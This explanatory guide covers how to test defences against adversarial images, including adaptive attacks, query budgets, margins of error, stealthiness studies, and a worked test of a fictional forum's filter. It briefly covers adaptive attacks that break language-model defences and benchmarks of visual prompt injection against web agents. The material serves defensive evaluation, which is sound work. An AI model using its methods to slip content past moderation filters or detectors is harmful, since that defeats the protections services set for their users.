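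Findings should go to the provider before anyone else. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), who broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, first contacted each defence's designers and offered to share code or altered images. All but one team replied and agreed that the attacks worked. Companies set their own conditions for reports. Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is needed to prove a weakness and to coordinate the timing of publication, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process. A 2024 study described in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside researchers, and that companies sometimes suspended people who reported flaws.

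### An attacker who knows the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the tester designs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the owner then changes the defence, the tester has to design the attack again.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) supports testing against an attacker who knows this much, even if owners doubt that real attackers do. It cites Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defence may keep a small secret as long as the owner can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out from the service's answers. The random number that Blacklight mixes into its fingerprints appears to meet both conditions, but a fixed amount added to every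 score fails the second, because an attacker who knows the correct score can subtract it from the one the service returns.

Ordinary testing can't replace an attack. If a classifier fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker may be able to search for one directly.

Designers have largely accepted this argument, though accepting it hasn't been enough. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Almost all of the thirteen they broke had been through such a test. The same mistakes kept coming up:

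- The designers reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one.
- The attack left out part of the defence, often the step that processes the image before classification.
- The attack tried to beat every component of a complicated defence, when beating one or two would have been enough.
- The designers used a single search method, or stopped it too early. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the classifier's mistakes, and a score-based or label-only search can still find those.
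- The attack pursued a number that didn't match success.

The last mistake is easy to make with a service that returns several labels. Suppose a forum blocks a picture if either of two labels, "nudity" or "explicit", scores above 0.8, and both start at 0.95. If a tester's program tries to lower the average of the two, it will rank a picture that scores 0.85 and 0.10 ahead of one that scores 0.78 on both, even though the forum blocks the first and publishes the second. The program should instead lower whichever score is higher. With the wrong objective, even a perfect search could fail and make the filter look strong.

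All thirteen defences were claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model, so the results don't show how well each would work behind an API. They are better evidence about how designers test their own work. The same problem has persisted in defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of these and reached success rates above 90 percent against most, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

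It helps to run several different attacks and score each image by the attack that does best on it. Suppose that out of 200 images, attack A succeeds on images 1 to 100 and attack B on images 61 to 160. Each has a success rate of 50 percent, but at least one of them works on 160 images, or 80 percent. An attacker who can't tell in advance which will work has to run both, so the 80 percent should be reported with their combined cost.

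Attack programs can have bugs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which re-examined an image defence, recommends saving the finished images to disk and checking them with a second program used only for this purpose. The second program should use the original defence and data, and check that each change stays within the limit.

### A fair budget for the attacker

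Researchers disagree about how much computation and how many queries an attacker should be allowed. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computation, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they don't count a few days of processor time as real protection. Debenedetti and colleagues allow at most 1,000 flagged queries per image, since a monitored service would probably stop anyone who made more. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows 10 rounds of queries by an attacker who knows the defence's prompts and decision rules but not its weights.

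These positions are compatible if the tester treats computing and queries separately. The test should allow plenty of computing, because the attacker does it on their own machines, where the service can't limit it. The service can limit queries, and the threat model sets a price for them. For the forum described earlier, at $50 per image and $1 per flag, the budget is 50 flagged queries per image.

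The attack is also worth running at ten times the budget. Carlini and colleagues say a success outside the stated limits is useful to know about but doesn't break the defence. An owner would still worry if the larger budget raised the success rate from 5 to 80 percent, because new attacks keep reducing the budget needed.

### What to write down

| Line on the results sheet | How to count it |
|---|---|
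| Success rate | Successes divided by all the images that the service classified correctly before the attack |
| Total and flagged queries | Both numbers, with failed attacks included |
| Queries before detection | Queries up to the first alarm, and whether the attack had already succeeded |
| False alarms | Innocent alarms per day on real traffic |
| Accuracy for honest users | The same ordinary images, with and without the defences |
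| Delay for honest users | Added processing time, plus the wait for anything the service holds for review |
| Money | Fees, accounts and computing, divided by the number of successes |

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately so that readcan put their own prices into the cost formula. The owner can count false alarms by running the detector on live traffic for a week and recording its alarms without acting on them, so that customers are not affected.

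### How many images are enough

A success rate from a sample is only an estimate. If a fraction *p* of *n* independent images succeed, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

With 200 images and a measured success rate of 90 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/200), or about 4 percentage points. With 60 images and a measured rate of 50 percent, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/60), or about 13 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 63 percent.

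| Images | Margin at 10 or 90% | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.6 points | 12.7 points |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 3.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Comparing two defences takes even more, because both results are uncertain. If one defence lets through 60 percent of 200 images and the other lets through 50 percent of a different 200, the margin on the difference is almost 10 points, so the defences are only just distinguishable. Testing both on the same images usually gives a narrower margin.

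The formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it then gives a margin of zero. As a rule of thumb, the true success rate in that case could be as high as 3/*n*, which is 1.5 percent for 200 images and 5 percent for 60.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. It doesn't measure how effective the attack was, and it is valid only if the images are independent. Frames from the same video are so similar that 200 of them give an effective sample size closer to 1 than to 200.

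### Why live results need a date

A live service can change without notice, while an isolated copy changes only when its owner changes it. Success rates for the same transfer attack can differ widely between versions of GPT, so a result for "GPT" with no version or date is of little use. Testers should record the date, the model version if the service gives one, the thresholds and the account type. They can also send the same few dozen unaltered pictures at the start and end of each run. If the answers differ, the service probably changed during the run.

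Many attacks and some defences are random, so repeated runs help show how much of the result is luck. Suppose five runs each succeed on half the images. If the attack succeeds on the same half every time, an attacker gains nothing by trying again. If every image has an independent 50 percent chance on each run, an attacker who tries five times succeeds on about 97 percent of them. The average is the same in both cases, so the tester needs to record the result for each image in each run. When calculating the margin of error, the tester should count five runs on 200 images as 200 images, not 1,000.

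A stateful detector makes tests harder to repeat because it may recognise pictures from the previous run and raise an alarm at once. The tester should empty the query store between runs on an internal copy, but needs fresh pictures for each run on a live service.

### What people and simple detectors notice

An attack that fools the classifier can still fail if compression removes the alteration to the image, a detector finds it or a moderator sees it. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, June 2025) measured all three. The team altered photographs of cats to make a laboratory classifier, ResNet152V2, label them as dogs, using 150 samples for each of four score-based attacks. The attacks were SimBA, which changes individual pixel values; SimBA-DCT, which adds wave-like patterns; Square Attack; and the team's own ECLIPSE, which smooths its estimated gradient and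 uses a surrogate model to choose where to change the picture.

The team compressed the finished images as JPEG files and measured how far confidence in "dog" fell. It then trained simple detectors to tell altered images from unaltered ones by their frequency patterns (the amounts of coarse and fine detail). Finally, 127 people rated a mix of altered and unaltered pictures from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered).

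The table's detector column gives the chance that a detector scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | Lost under 0.3 of confidence after JPEG | Lost under 0.05 | Detector | Ratings of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89% | 19% | 0.50 | 63% |
| SimBA | 4% | 2% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 5% | 1% | 0.73 | 82% |
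| Square Attack | 27% | 15% | 0.96 | 9% |

Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE has the best balance, which seems fair, but they describe the 89 percent as its success rate after compression. That figure only counts images that lost less than 0.3 of confidence. ECLIPSE stops once the "dog" score passes 0.5, so an image that finishes at 0.52 and loses 0.25 would drop to 0.27, and the classifier might well label it a cat again. By the stricter measure, 19 percent survived, against 15 percent for Square Attack. With 150 samples each, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the two attacks may survive compression equally well.

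The machine tests allowed changes of up to 0.1, or about 26 brightness steps, while the survey used pictures with a limit of 0.05. Nobody rated the pictures used in the compression and detection tests, where the changes were probably easier to spot. ECLIPSE also took a median of 8,125 queries, which would give a stateful detector many queries to compare.

Respondents were looking for alterations, so they probably noticed more than someone scrolling through a forum would. Those who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher scores to every kind of picture, including unaltered ones. Most respondents were probably under 30, since the team recruited through student mailing lists and social media. Still, people with and without a scientific background ranked the attacks in the same order.

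All the survey pictures had the same L∞ limit, yet the share of ratings at 0 or 1 ranged from 9 to 82 percent. A norm measures the size of the changes to pixel values, not their arrangement. For example, eight neighbouring pixels of clear sky might each have a brightness of 200. One attacker raises all eight by 5. Another alternately raises and lowers them by 5, giving 205, 195, 205 and so on. Both changes have an L∞ norm of 5 and an L2 norm of about 14.1. The first leaves the sky smooth, while the second makes every pixel differ from its neighbour by 10. A detector that only measures differences between neighbours would catch the second and miss the first. In a patch of grass, where neighbouring pixels might already differ by 40, it could miss both.

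A detector's accuracy can mislead, as a small norm can. The detector trained on ECLIPSE images was 87 percent accurate but no better than guessing, because most of its test images were unaltered and it labeled nearly every image unaltered.

The visibility of the changes matters most where a person reviews the picture. In the commercial test by Debenedetti and colleagues, the changes were noticeable, but the pictures kept the content that the filter was meant to block. A tester should therefore ask people separately whether the picture still shows what it showed before and whether it looks altered.

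### A fictional forum, line by line

Larkfield, an invented forum, receives 400,000 pictures a day. It has an adversarially trained filter and a stateful detector that holds suspicious posts for a moderator. It suspends an account after seven flags, and a replacement account costs $7. Before the test, the owner sets targets for an attacker who knows all the defences but not the weights and will spend $50 per image. The tester works on an isolated copy of the forum, using harmless pictures that the filter confidently blocks. An attack counts as a success only if the forum publishes the picture without review.

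| Line | Target | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of repeated search | At most 10% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | Pass |
| Median queries per image | Recorded only | 71, of which 50 flagged | None |
| First alarm within 30 queries | At least 80% of attacks | 176 of 200 (88%) | Pass |
| Attacker's cost per success | At least $500 | $1,091 | Pass |
| Success of one image prepared on a surrogate | At most 20% | 11 of 60 (18%) | Inconclusive |
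| False alarms on real traffic | At most 100 a day | 480 a day | Fail |
| Accuracy on 20,000 ordinary pictures | Loss of at most 1 point | 96.8% to 96.5% | Pass |
| Added delay for 99% of uploads | At most 0.2 seconds | 0.14 seconds | Pass |

The service passes the repeated-search test because even the upper end of the margin of error, about 7 percent, is below the target. The 191 failures cost the attacker $50 each and the nine successes averaged $30, for a total of $9,820, or $1,091 per success. With a budget of $500 per image, the attack succeeds on 31 percent of images. The service still passes, but the owner should repeat the test when a cheaper attack appears.

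The measured transfer rate is below its 20 percent target, but the margin of error is about 10 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 28 percent. The tester used only 60 pictures because people had to judge each one. If the true rate is 18 percent, showing that it is below the target would take about 1,400 pictures. The owner might do better to strengthen the filter than to pay for that test.

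The false alarms are a clear failure. At two minutes each, 480 alarms take 16 hours of moderator time every day. The 480 people whose posts are held might also wait hours for their pictures to appear. The delay line does not show these waits, because its target covers only the fastest 99 percent of uploads and the held posts are 0.12 percent.

Larkfield's owner raises the detector's threshold, and false alarms fall to 90 a day. This changes the defence, so the tester has to adapt the attack and run it again. The repeated search now succeeds on 19 of 200 pictures, or 9.5 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That result has gone from a pass to inconclusive, and the owner has to choose between testing more pictures and paying for more moderators.
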